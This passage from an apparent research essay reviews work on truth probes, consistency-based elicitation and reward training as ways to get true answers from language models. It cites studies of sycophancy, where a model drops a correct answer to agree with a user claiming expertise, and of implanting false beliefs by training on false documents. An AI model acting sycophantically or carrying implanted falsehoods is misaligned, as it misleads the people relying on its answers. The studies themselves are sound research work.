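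That failure now seems to depend partly on which layer of the network researchers probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on simple facts label negated sentences almost entirely backwards in early layers but handle them well in the middle layers.

Other failures have been harder to overcome. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and events in fiction. They measured how often each probe ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on one kind of truth mostly worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

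Post-training seems to have made this worse. In two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before post-training, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so the models contain a general signal for truth. However, pushing a model's activity along that general direction made its answers slightly worse. Premise 6 requires the model to use this signal when choosing what to say, and the result suggests it may not.

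A probe can't separate two properties that always occur together in its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on answers that follow instructions can't distinguish "true" from "what the instructions called for", and that ordinary validation doesn't reveal the confusion. To detect a similar confusion between what is true and what everyone believes, researchers would need true statements that everyone disbelieves, and they can't label those without already knowing the answers.

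Researchers often exclude such cases from their tests. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on role-playing models, using only questions that the model's usual assistant persona answered correctly. This was reasonable for a study of lying, but it means the probes were tested only on facts the model would have stated when not role-playing.

A probe may also read a model's belief correctly and still return a falsehood, because the model believes the falsehood. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes read a model's belief, which can differ from the truth. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on false documents to see how deeply they would absorb the claims. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, the implanted beliefs behaved much like real knowledge, but were brittle if they contradicted basic facts about the world. Premises 4 and 5 would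 lead us to expect roughly this result, since the other things a model has learned can count against a false claim only if they are relevant to that claim.

### Looking for answers that fit together

Consistency methods use no labels, so raters can't pass on their mistakes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model finds coherent. If $y_i$ is the label on statement $x_i$ and $D$ is the whole labelled set, the method looks for the labels with the highest

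$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled statements}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that are both labelled true. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds one statement at a time, and revises earlier labels that no longer fit.

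On TruthfulQA, a model fine-tuned on labels found this way did as well as one fine-tuned on the correct labels. The method could also draw out an ability that people couldn't have taught. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people correctly identified the man's 60% of the time. The method reached 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, while training on people's labels and ordinary post-training both did worse.

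This is good evidence that pretrained models contain knowledge that raters would fail to reward. But like earlier consistency methods, this method can't in principle single out truth, because labels for "most people say so" could be just as consistent with each other. On TruthfulQA, the search settled on truth, perhaps because the prompt asked whether each claim was true and the corpus contains many writers who correct misconceptions. When Wen and colleagues counted poems as better if they mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing led the model to sort poems that way.

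In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on data where something else stands out more than truth. When the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost all of them produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, saying that a character agreed with a particular solution to a maths problem cut most methods' accuracy by over ten percentage points. The tests used fairly small models, so stronger ones might do better. The researchers also warn that such failures would go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods on questions whose answers they don't know.

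### Mathematics and checkable rewards

In 2026, AI systems answered mathematical questions that no earlier text had answered, such as the Jacobian conjecture. This is only weak evidence for the argument from prediction, because today's strongest models have also trained on problems with checkable answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) distinguishes reasoning models such as GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 by their training with reinforcement learning.

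Rewarding answers that pass an independent check can correct a shared error that prediction would preserve. Suppose a model learns from a corpus in which nearly everyone forgets to carry, so when asked for 17 + 15 it gives 22 a probability of 99% and 32 a probability of 1%. Developers then let it try the sum 100 times and reward any answer that matches a count of real objects, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. There is a 63% chance that at least one attempt gives 32, and rewarding it makes 32 more likely next time. With enough rounds, the model will almost always answer 32.

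Pretraining still contributed to this. If it had given 32 a probability of one in a million, 100 attempts would have had only a 0.01% chance of producing it, leaving almost nothing to reward. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that several methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels using only a pretrained model and unlabelled questions, so some ability is present before any reward. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that reasoning would improve "both with better models and with special training". By their second interview, he suspected that developers were designing such training with benchmarks in mind, which might explain why models did better on tests than in real use.

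To credit prediction with a mathematical discovery, researchers would have to measure how often the model reached the answer before it was trained with rewards. They would also have to account for any search, since a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the one that passes a check can succeed even if its model is nearly always wrong.

Even then, an open conjecture differs from a shared error, because mathematicians know they don't know the answer. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, whereas somebody has to examine people's hands to find out whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis.
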